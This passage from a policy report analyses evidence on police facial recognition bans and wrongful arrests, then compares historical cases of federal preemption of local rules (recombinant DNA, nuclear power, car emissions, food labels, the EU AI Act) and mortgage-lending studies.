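Some of the findings only seem to conflict, because the studies measure different things. Clearance can fall after a ban without any change in crime, especially if criminals did not know that police had the software. Of the two large adoption studies, the 268-city study found no wider racial gap in arrests for violent offenses, while Johnson and colleagues looked at arrests overall. They could both be right if the wider gap comes from shoplifting, drug sales and other minor crimes.

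A ban also doesn't simply reverse the effects of adoption, because a department that adopts facial recognition may buy cameras and train analysts at the same time, and it keeps both when a council bans the software. Some departments had barely used the software before they lost access to it.

The timing of the bans is a more serious problem. Most of them passed in 2020 and 2021, when homicide rose nationally and policing changed after George Floyd's murder. Carrier Management (2022) reported that homicides in New Orleans rose 67% over two years that overlapped with its ban. In a simple before-and-after comparison, much of that rise would look like an effect of the ban. Difference-in-differences removes the national part of the rise, but not the part specific to the kind of city that passes a ban. Such cities tended to have large protests and councils willing to confront the police, and either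 could have affected arrests. The 268-city study ends in 2020, before most bans had been in force for a full year, so it avoids much of this problem but provides little evidence about bans.

Researchers also have to decide which cities used facial recognition, and police departments often hid their use. The Marshall Project (2025) noted that San Francisco and Austin police had other agencies run searches for them during their bans. A study that records those cities as having no access will tend to underestimate the effect of a fully effective ban.

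With only eight or 14 cities under a ban, the usual formulas can make an estimate look more certain than it is. *Juvenile Deception Interrogation Bans and Case Clearances*, a preliminary study of state laws against lying to young suspects, uses a method better suited to a small number of adopters. It assigns fake laws to other, randomly chosen states and counts how often they appear to have an effect as large as the real ones. For arrests, this happened about 56% of the time, so the average effect was indistinguishable from chance. That average also obscured a rise of 4.4 percentage points in Oregon's overall clearance rate and a fall of 2.1 points in Colorado's. Researchers could test the facial recognition bans in the same way.

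### The most that 13 searches could do

A simpler check is to estimate how many crimes, at most, police could have solved with the searches a ban prevented. New Orleans has unusually good records for this because, after repealing its ban, the city council required police to log each search request.

Verite News (2023) reported that officers made 15 requests from October 2022 to July 2023, and that the state intelligence center ran 13 of them. Five searches produced a possible identity. Investigators judged two of those to be bad matches, and in a third case they arrested a different man. The other two cases were still open, and no match had led to an arrest.

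Suppose the city had 3,000 violent crimes in those nine months, a hypothetical figure. If each of the 13 searches had solved a crime that would otherwise have gone unsolved, the clearance rate would have risen by 13/3,000, or 0.43 percentage points. If only the five possible identities had led to such solutions, the increase would have been 0.17 points, and if only the two open cases had been solved this way, it would have been 0.07 points.

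No statistical study could detect effects that small in one city. If police normally clear 40% of 3,000 crimes, chance alone would typically move the clearance rate by about 0.9 percentage points from one such period to the next, which is twice the most that the 13 searches could have added.

The results in the log improved little afterward. By Ng's count, police had made 19 requests after nearly a year, of which 15 went through. Six produced matches, three of them wrong, and the first arrest came in September 2023. Federal monitors found that only one of the 19 requests made during 2023 had helped investigators, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Several investigators told the monitors they were reluctant to ask again because results were slow and rarely useful. Poor footage was part of the problem. Bryan Lagarde, who directs Project NOLA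 and has an interest in criticizing the city's cameras, told Government Technology that they capture faces clearly only up to about 25 feet away.

A ban could have a larger effect in a city that uses facial recognition heavily. According to the AI Incident Database, Miami's 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024 led to at least 186 arrests, or about 47 a year from 625 searches. If Miami had 15,000 crimes a year that might call for a search (again an invented number), those arrests would add 0.3 percentage points to its clearance rate. Even if every search had solved a crime, the gain would be 4.2 points. So if the drop that Kim and Joo found is larger than a point or two, lost searches probably explain only part of it.

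These numbers make it unlikely that bans on searches caused large changes in a city's overall crime. They can't rule out small harms, because solving one more murder would barely change any of the rates in these studies. Eugene Green, who sponsored the repeal in New Orleans, told Ng that if the technology solved one crime in ten years without abuse, it would be a victory for the city. A null result gives someone who accepts that standard no reason to change their mind.

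The calculation also covers only searches, because the New Orleans log did not include Project NOLA's live alerts, which contributed to dozens of arrests. In London, a live facial recognition pilot in Croydon led to 173 arrests in 24 operations, about seven per operation, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. A ban on live recognition could therefore prevent far more arrests than a ban on searches.

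It is unclear whether the live alerts reduced crime in New Orleans. The murder rate there fell by 39% in 2024, compared with 23% nationally, The Tulane Hullabaloo reported. New Orleans had recently had the highest murder rate of any American city, so its rate had unusually far to fall even without the cameras. Reason noted that crime also fell in most large cities without live facial recognition.

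### Wrongful arrests

The strongest evidence that facial recognition harms innocent people comes from individual cases. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested because of a false match. Three of the cases involved police in Detroit, and the others involved police in places such as St. Louis, Phoenix, New York, Reno and Fargo, North Dakota. By June the count was 15, across ten states, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

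At least two more cases belong on the list. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In Minnesota, Kylese Perryman spent days in jail after Bloomington police and the Hennepin County sheriff's office linked him to a robbery and carjacking, according to Townhall (2026). The same sheriff's office ran searches for Minneapolis police before that city's ban. These two cases bring the total to at least 17, though the number depends heavily on who compiles it. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted only nine as of March 2026.

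None of the 17 known arrests involves the police of a city whose ban was in force at the time. This would be likely whether or not the bans worked. If the cities with bans have 2% of the country's population, and each arrest would have had a 2% chance of happening in one of them without the bans, the chance that none would have happened there is 0.98¹⁷, or about 71%.

The known cases are also an unknown fraction of the total. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of AI incidents mixes how often people report harm, how widely they use a system and how often each use does harm. Detroit's three cases might mean that its police made mistakes more often than other forces, that they ran more searches, or that the victims found good lawyers. According to the AI Incident Database, prosecutors in Miami told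 fewer than 7% of defendants that police had used the technology.

Arrests based on false facial recognition matches can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail on Maryland fraud warrants, but the ACLU publicized the false match only in April 2026. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 was the first such arrest to become known, and two from 2019 became public later.

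Kimberlee Williams's case also exposes a gap in bans on police use. A bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search. The investigator told police in one county about the software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. A rule like the one in Minneapolis, which forbids the knowing use of a match, would have covered the first county but probably not the other two. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that police in Reno also relied on a match from a private security system.

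A ban also doesn't protect a city's residents from police elsewhere. Three of the 14 people on the ACLU's April list were in a different state from the police who sought their arrest. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee over a Fargo case, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). If police search photos from the whole country, someone in San Francisco can go to jail because of a mistake by police in another city, where she can't vote for the council.

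### Detroit's restrictions

Detroit never banned facial recognition, but a 2019 policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. In February 2023, officers nonetheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking.

The policy allowed police to use a lineup to confirm the match. The software finds people who resemble the suspect, so if police then show a witness one of those people among strangers who resemble the suspect less, the witness will tend to pick the lookalike. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. In Robert Williams's case, the person who picked him had seen the theft only on surveillance video.

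Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams, police need independent, reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they can hold a lineup based on a facial recognition match. They also may not request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup. The settlement required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain a warrant, and the department says it has completed the audit.

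Detroit officers requested 115 facial recognition searches in 2020. They made about 100 requests in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to figures BridgeDetroit obtained. Only one of the nine produced a lead. San Francisco recorded about one request a year under its ban and Austin about four, so Detroit's restrictions brought recorded use close to the level in cities that had banned the technology.

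The new policy, which the department credits for the decline, can't be the whole explanation because it took effect in August 2024. If officers had kept searching at the 2023 rate until then, they would have made about 58 searches by the end of July, twice as many as they made in all of 2024. They must have cut back before the policy took effect, perhaps because of the lawsuits. The department says its reports include any searches it requests from the Michigan State Police, but BridgeDetroit was still waiting for the state's records to check this.

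Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrests by Detroit police after Woodruff's. This absence would be likely even if the rules had not made each search safer. If Detroit made about 100 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, its three known wrongful arrests amount to about one per 167 searches. At nine searches a year, that rate would produce one wrongful arrest about every 19 years.

Other governments have started to adopt Detroit's approach. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law, and a public draft of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would forbid arrests based only on a match and a lineup. In November 2026 the federal judge in Osorio's case, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". If higher courts agree, police everywhere would have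 to meet at least that standard, and cities could still ban the technology. But the standard might be weaker than Detroit's, because a court could accept a lineup as corroboration.

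## Case histories of earlier technologies: who set the rules and what followed

Cities or states have tried to regulate genetic engineering, nuclear power, cars and food labels, and each time Congress had to decide how much to leave to them. The European Union has recently made a similar decision about live facial recognition.

### Cambridge stops the experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, for example by inserting an animal gene into a bacterium. The biologists who developed the technique in the early 1970s worried that they might accidentally make a harmless germ dangerous. In 1974 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked for a pause in certain experiments, and in 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, turned these into guidelines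 in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms. At first they bound only researchers whom NIH funded, as Johnson explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), so private companies could ignore them.

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat the research as a matter of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad powers. Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

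In July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended. The moratorium probably covered only the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, as two accounts from the time report (Science for the People's *Current Opinion* and Time's *Doomsday*), though Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work.

The city also appointed a review board of residents, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. Cambridge Day reports that seven members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. They agreed that the research should proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some additions.

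The council adopted their recommendations in February 1977 by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including corporate ones. It also required P3 laboratories to use certified bacteria and to check, as far as possible, whether engineered organisms were surviving in their workers' intestines. It banned P4 experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories.

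The councilors did not need to be molecular biologists, because they borrowed the federal technical standards and added enforcement and a few precautions. They also required a city committee to approve the change whenever NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, so the city would not automatically follow NIH if it relaxed its standards. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) is easier on researchers, because NIH's amendments now count as approved if the city's health commissioner does not act on them within 60 days. But if NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force in Cambridge.

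### The override that Congress never passed

In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend the NIH guidelines to every laboratory in the country. Much of the fight was over whether cities could still set stricter rules. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard lobbied intensively for a federal override, arguing that researchers would otherwise have to choose a university based on its city's regulations. In a 1977 letter to Senator Edward Kennedy, the genetics department at Stanford University Medical Center objected that if every locality reopened the debate, nobody would know what counted as reasonably safe. Kennedy, who sponsored the Senate bill, wanted to let local governments set stricter rules.

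The House bill was closer to Harvard's position, though it looked like a compromise. Zimmerman writes in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House staff paper, that a local rule would have had to be stricter than the federal one and "necessary" to protect health or the environment. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* notes that such a standard usually requires strict proof. The feared accidents had not happened, so nobody could prove that recombinant DNA was dangerous, and a city that acted out of caution would probably have lost in court. The same test would be hard to meet for frontier AI, where the worst feared harms have not happened either.

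The bill would also have restricted cities' power over activities that the federal government had decided not to regulate. Zimmerman explains that its drafters deliberately defined recombinant DNA broadly, so that if NIH exempted some experiments from its guidelines, the override would still cover them and cities could not simply regulate those experiments themselves.

The two main bills cleared their committees, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate. The Office of Technology Assessment (1981), which advised Congress on science, attributed this partly to lobbying by scientists and partly to a growing belief that the risks were smaller than first feared. Researchers had found, for instance, that genes pass between higher and lower forms of life in nature, so the technique might be less novel than it had seemed. NIH had also broadened its advisory committee. Zimmerman put more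 of the blame on the many amendments about procedural details. Cambridge's example may also have mattered a little, since a White House aide told Chira that the city had "worked out a liveable compromise" and that he would hate to override it.

Federally funded researchers had to follow the NIH guidelines, and companies in places like Cambridge had to follow local law. Companies elsewhere had no binding rules specific to the technique. Johnson reports that most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. NIH relaxed the guidelines several times, and in 1981 it exempted research with the strain of bacteria that about 80% of studies used.

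### What happened to biotechnology in Cambridge

Harvard's scientists faced setbacks at first. They had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or in other cities until their own was ready. Workers in one Harvard laboratory said the moratorium had kept them from pursuing a discovery that University of California researchers made in spring 1977. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays under the city's rules, ran gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory. This resembled the San Francisco police's workaround, except that Gilbert moved the work itself, along with any risk it carried.

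Some companies avoided regulation as well. In California, Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared public demands for rules elsewhere, and Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. Although these choices look like the beginning of a race to the bottom, Biogen, a company founded by an international group of scientists, chose Cambridge in 1980 despite an investor's warning about the city's biohazard committee. Its executives reasoned that Cambridge had already had its fight over the technology, while there was "uncertainty in surrounding communities."

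Biogen's application revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and the company then helped the city write a new one. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees but resisted an annual review of its permit because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city might close a year later.

Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no ordinance. Two hundred residents came to a meeting about it, the city would not issue a permit, and local officials appeared ready to ban the research. The firm opened in Boston instead, where residents were also demanding rules, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, about 90 communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA. Scheffler attributes much of the spread of these rules to the industry, whose trade group promoted an ordinance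 modeled on Cambridge's. Banks and landlords also wanted evidence of local approval before they would finance or lease a laboratory.

The evidence suggests that strict rules did not drive the biotech industry out of Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, make the stronger claim that the ordinance anchored the industry in the city, where 130 biotech companies now hold permits. The evidence for this is weaker, because Biogen's scientific advisers considered it of "key importance" to be near Harvard or MIT. A town without such universities might have lost its companies to a more lenient neighbor.

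The safety record does not show that the ordinance worked either. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from this research anywhere, including places without local rules. The rules also did not prevent every mistake. In June 1982 a Biogen technician in Cambridge poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, though the company said the organism was not dangerous.

### Nuclear safety and nuclear economics

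Nuclear power began as a federal monopoly. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors with a federal license. The federal government decided whether a reactor was safe, while states kept their older authority over electricity, including whether a region needed a new plant, where it could go and what customers would pay.

Courts rejected state and local attempts to regulate nuclear safety. They struck down Minnesota's limits on radioactive discharges from nuclear plants. A federal court struck down a New York City ordinance that required a permit to operate a reactor there, according to *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2011).

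In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven method of permanently disposing of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The Court stated that a state moratorium based on safety "falls squarely within the prohibited field", but it upheld California's law because the state said its concern was economic. Plants with nowhere to send spent fuel could fill their storage pools and have to shut down, which would make nuclear power an unreliable investment.

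The utilities had good reasons to doubt this explanation. The legislature had passed the law as an alternative to a ballot measure that cited harm to land and people, and a companion provision mentioned safety. California's utilities commission could already reject uneconomical plants one at a time.

The Court declined to investigate the legislators' true motives. It noted that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and that California could have blocked each new reactor on economic grounds anyway. If states misused that power, Congress could take it away. Two justices agreed with the result but thought a state could also refuse new reactors on safety grounds.

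A state could therefore stop nuclear construction as long as it gave a legally acceptable reason. No utility has started building a reactor in California since the ruling, but the law may have had little effect, because utilities ordered hardly any reactors anywhere in the country for decades after 1978. If Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government, states might similarly be able to restrict AI through their control over land and electricity for data centers.

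In November 1988, 57% of voters in Oakland, California, approved an ordinance making the city a nuclear-free zone. Nevins writes in *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* that many such measures were symbolic but that Oakland's had "real teeth". The ordinance gave anyone doing nuclear weapons work in the city two years to stop. It also barred the city from buying from weapons makers or investing in them unless it had no reasonable alternative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989).

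The federal government had not sued any of the more than 150 other American communities that had declared themselves nuclear-free. It sued Oakland in September 1989, a few months after the city gave notice that it would try to enforce its law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy*. The government apparently considered local defiance worth a lawsuit only when it might have an effect.

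Oakland lost because defense and atomic energy are federal responsibilities. Oakland Wiki's *Measure T* adds that the city council reaffirmed what it legally could in 1992, and that in 2013 the contractor for a city surveillance center turned out to be violating the measure. Oakland seems to have kept some control over its own purchases after losing the power to restrict everyone else. By that distinction, facial recognition bans on city departments are legally safer than state rules for AI developers.

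### A second standard for cars

California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to copy. When New York and Pennsylvania started considering limits of their own, the carmakers asked for a national standard. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but it let California apply for a waiver to keep stricter rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry had learned it could tolerate two standards but no more.

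Since 1977, other states have been free to adopt California's vehicle emission standards in place of the federal ones, but not to write their own. More than a dozen have adopted California's. This arrangement preserves some of the state experimentation that Brandeis described without forcing manufacturers to build a different car for every state. The drawback is that only California may experiment, and Congress chose it because of its smog in the 1960s.

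The arrangement also depends on federal consent. In June 2025 President Trump signed three congressional resolutions that revoked California's waivers for its rules on zero-emission cars, zero-emission trucks and pollution from heavy-duty engines. Congress used a 1996 law that lets it cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority, although GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that a waiver was not such a rule. California and ten other states sued the same day.

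The 1996 law also forbids an agency to reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress authorizes it. If the resolutions are valid, they could prevent a later administration from restoring the waivers. A state that relies on a waiver can lose, in one vote, authority it has held for decades, and its manufacturers have to plan both for keeping the waiver and for losing it.

### Vermont's label lasts a month

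In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. The law took effect in July 2016, and less than a month later President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state labels and set a national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins call the federal standard far weaker. For example, it lets a company print a code for shoppers to scan with their phones, instead of stating on the package that the food is modified.

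Vermont was the only state whose labeling law had taken effect, but about half the states had labeling bills or ballot initiatives pending. Connecticut and Maine had already passed laws that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones. Such triggers help when each state would rather wait for another to go first, because they let several states commit without any of them acting alone. Food companies could also see from these triggers that a rule in one state could quickly lead to rules in many others.

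Congress probably gave up little safety by choosing the weaker labeling rule, since most experts agreed that modified foods posed no additional risk and many thought prominent labels would mislead shoppers. The weaker rule was a greater loss for people who wanted to avoid these foods for other reasons. The same sequence of events would do much more harm if the technology were dangerous.

### Europe divides the decision

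The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The prohibition took effect in February 2025.

Police in a member state may use these exceptions only if national law allows it. Each state may permit all, some or none of them, and may impose stricter rules. Police also generally need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use of live recognition. In an emergency they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

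The Act sets only minimum restrictions, so a country whose residents dislike live recognition can keep it out entirely, and one that wants it can have a limited version. This preserves much of the advantage Oates saw in local choice. The Act also treats work done on behalf of the police as law enforcement, which makes it harder for police to avoid the rules by relying on private groups. A private network that sent alerts to officers, like the one in New Orleans, would probably count. But searches of recorded images fall under looser rules, and the Act does not cover national security.

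A central ban still depends on national governments to respect it. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. Civil liberties groups argued that this violated the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can take a member state to court over such a law, but a case can take years, so a ruling may come too late to protect people at a particular march.

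### Do the patterns hold?

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that, historically, Congress has usually replaced the state rules it preempts. They also find that it tends to act after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched, and that it rarely takes over a whole policy area. The table compares these patterns with the five cases, treating the two decisions about cars separately.

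| Case | Central replacement | Lower-level rules beforehand | Power left to lower governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1977–78 | None, because the bills failed | Several, often based on NIH's guidelines | Full |
| Nuclear power, 1954 | Federal licensing | Almost none on reactors | Need, location and price, but not safety |
| Car emissions, 1967 | Federal limits | California's, with others under consideration | California may seek a waiver |
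| California's waivers, 2025 | Nothing new | California's, copied by other states | Federal standards, unless the lawsuit succeeds |
| Modified food labels, 2016 | A weaker federal label | One in effect, many proposed | Almost none over these labels |
| Live facial recognition in the EU, 2024 | A prohibition with exceptions | Few specific national laws | Whether to open the exceptions |

The claim about replacement rules fits the cases well until 2025, when Congress took away California's stricter standards without strengthening the federal ones. It also doesn't predict how strong a replacement will be. The federal rule that replaced Vermont's label was much weaker than the state law, while the one that replaced the 1967 emissions limits left California free to be stricter.

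The claim about timing is less reliable. The federal government controlled reactors before states could write conflicting rules. With recombinant DNA, local laws multiplied and Congress still did nothing. One reason may be that Cambridge and the towns that copied it relied on the same NIH guidelines, so their laws did not conflict much. States that want to avoid preemption could likewise base their laws on a common text.

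Congress gave the federal government sole authority over nuclear safety but left states enough power over electricity to stop new reactors. Whether it took the "whole field" depends on whether the field is nuclear safety or nuclear power as a whole. A utility that wanted to build a reactor in California could reasonably complain that Congress had left the states too much power.

This is a weak test because Fu and Phillips-Robins drew their patterns partly from nuclear power, car emissions and food labels, so those cases were likely to fit. Recombinant DNA is the only new American case, and the EU, which has no Congress, is not comparable. Their history also concentrates on technologies for which Congress did preempt state law. Testing whether a growing number of state laws leads to preemption would also require cases in which the laws multiplied and Congress did not act, such as police facial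 recognition.

Hindsight affects which cases people choose and how they interpret them. Cambridge's ordinance looks like a sensible compromise because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than scientists had feared. If a laboratory had caused an epidemic in 1979, historians would probably call the same ordinance reckless and judge Harvard's lobbyists even more harshly.

Nobody can observe what would have happened under different rules. Without the ordinance, Biogen might still have come to Cambridge, or residents might have blocked it as Somerville residents blocked the Genetics Institute. The cases can show that some outcomes are possible, such as an industry thriving under strict local rules, but not how likely they are.

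### When one regulator decides for everyone

One advantage of regulating complicated technologies nationally is that federal agencies can employ experts on a scale few states could match. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Fu and Phillips-Robins think federal expertise is one of the best arguments for national rules on the most capable AI models, especially where national security is involved.

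A single regulator can also become a bottleneck. Critics accuse both agencies of slowing innovation far more than safety requires, and a company that either one rejects has no other American regulator to try. Preemption in AI could lead to a federal agency that is slower and stricter than the states, although many supporters of preemption expect it to free developers from regulation.

A single national regulator can also be too lenient, which leaves the whole country with weak rules. The federal agency that first regulated nuclear power was responsible for promoting it as well. Congress created a separate safety regulator after several accidents, including a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966.

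The effect of having several regulators instead of one depends on whether a company needs permission from only one of them or from all of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose each regulator wrongly rejects 20% of safe products and wrongly approves 20% of dangerous ones, independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Safe products blocked | Dangerous products approved |
|---|---|---|
| One national regulator | 20% | 20% |
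| Any one of three towns | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| All three of three states | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A biotech company looking for a laboratory site needed approval from only one town. If each town independently misjudged 20% of products, three towns would all reject a safe product only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but at least one would approve a dangerous product 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If a company must instead satisfy every state in which it sells, the figures are reversed. Three states would block 48.8% of safe products, compared with 20% for a national regulator with the same error rate, but would let through only 0.8% of dangerous ones. Real regulators copy each other and share blind spots, so the differences would be smaller.

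A developer that sells a frontier model nationwide is closer to the last row if the states require approval. The 2025 state bills on frontier models mostly covered disclosure and whistleblower protections, which don't require developers to get approval. An approval bottleneck in AI would therefore be more likely to come from a future federal licensing agency than from state laws like these.

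## Statistical studies of state variation and preemption in other fields

In 2004 a federal regulator exempted some mortgage lenders from state consumer protection laws, but not their competitors in the same states. Economists could then estimate the effect of preemption by comparing the two groups, which isn't possible with a case history. Researchers have similarly used differences between states to study guns, smoking rules and data breaches.

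### Two kinds of lender in the same state

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Congress restricted the most expensive home loans in 1994, but it set the thresholds so high that the law covered only about 1% of subprime mortgages, according to *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015). North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999, and by January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had such laws. They commonly limited prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early) and required lenders to consider whether the borrower could repay. Eight states merely copied the federal thresholds, in several cases to override stricter local ordinances, according to *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010).

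In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey those laws. The OCC (2004) added two standards, one of which prohibited unfair and deceptive practices. Ding and colleagues nonetheless describe federal oversight as less strict and more opaque than the binding state laws it displaced.

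Loans were getting riskier everywhere in those years, so a rise in defaults at national banks would be weak evidence of the rule's effect. Ding and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences with an extra comparison. They followed about 1.1 million loans made in 47 states between 2002 and 2006, and counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. For national banks, they compared defaults in states with and without strong laws, before and after the rule. They then compared that change with the one at independent mortgage companies, whose legal position had stayed the same.

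The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinance loans, which replace a borrower's existing mortgage. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 0.653 times as high in states with strong laws as in other states. Afterward they were about 0.86 times as high, so the ratio rose by roughly 32%. The same ratio rose by about 10% for independent companies, and the researchers attribute the remaining increase of 20% to preemption (1.32/1.10 = 1.20). By the same kind of comparison, the odds that a fixed-rate refinance loan had risky features rose by about 52% for national banks in states with strong laws, against 18% for independent companies.

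Other loans changed less. For adjustable-rate refinance loans, the estimated effect on default was 1.2% in 2004 and zero in the next two years. For loans to buy a home, those from national banks did no worse than those from independent companies. State laws had placed lighter restrictions on purchase loans, so preemption had less to remove.

In the published article, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012) also found a larger increase in default risk among exempted loans. But they describe the results as most robust for adjustable-rate refinance loans, where the 2010 version had found almost no effect. Both versions support the conclusion that preemption made some refinance loans riskier. The size of the effect and the type of loan most affected evidently depend on choices in the analysis.

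Di Maggio and colleagues studied loan terms as well as defaults. Their 2015 draft covers nearly 7 million loans and compares national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so a local housing boom should affect both groups alike. In the most conservative estimate, preemption increased the share of national banks' loans with a prepayment penalty by about 14 percentage points, relative to other lenders. This was a large change, since only about 30% of loans in the sample had such a penalty. National banks also made more loans with penalty terms that state law would have prohibited, which links the change fairly directly to the preempted rules.

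In the published version, *Partial deregulation and competition*, Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019) compare national banks in states with these laws to those in states without them, and again find a significant increase in prepayment penalties.

They also find that preemption affected lenders that still had to follow state law. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors started making riskier loans too, using features that state law did not restrict. In the 2015 draft, these competitors became about 7% more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4% to 5% more likely to make interest-only loans. The effect was absent where national banks had little of the market. The draft's title called this a race to the bottom, because companies under different rules were competing for the same borrowers. Revesz disputed a different kind of race, in which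 states loosen their laws to attract companies, and no state did that here.

This finding casts doubt on the 20% estimate by Ding and colleagues, who treated the independent companies as unaffected. If preemption pushed those companies into riskier lending, subtracting the change in their loans removes part of preemption's effect, and the estimate is too low. Changes in which lenders counted as national banks could instead make the effect look too large. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved to national charters in 2004, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. If the riskiest lenders were the ones that moved, national banks' loans would have looked worse even if no lender had changed its behavior. Di Maggio and colleagues deal with part of this problem by treating JPMorgan and HSBC as national banks throughout.

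### How much of the mortgage crisis preemption explains

Mason, Kulick and Singer (2010), in *The Economic Impact of Eliminating Preemption of State Consumer Protection Laws*, object that national banks were too small a part of the subprime market to have caused the crisis. They cite OCC figures in which national banks and their subsidiaries accounted for only about 10% of subprime loans in 2006, with lower foreclosure rates than state-regulated lenders. The American Bankers Association supported their work. The National State Attorneys General Program at Columbia Law School funded the opposing 2010 report by Ding and colleagues, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010).

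The objection holds for the crisis as a whole. About 12% of the fixed-rate refinance loans in the 2010 sample defaulted. A 20% increase in the odds of default would raise that rate to about 14%. If a tenth of all such loans came from exempted banks, the overall rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Di Maggio and colleagues similarly estimate that the direct effect of preemption explains about 10% of the increase in risky loan features.

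But national banks' small share of the market doesn't refute the estimates for the loans that preemption covered, and national banks weren't the only preempted lenders. Ding and colleagues report that in states with strong laws, preempted lenders' share of high-cost loans grew from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. Those figures include federally chartered savings institutions, which a different regulator had exempted in 1996, and by 2007 the subprime market was collapsing. Even so, when lenders can choose their regulator, an exemption can come to cover much more of the market than it did at first.

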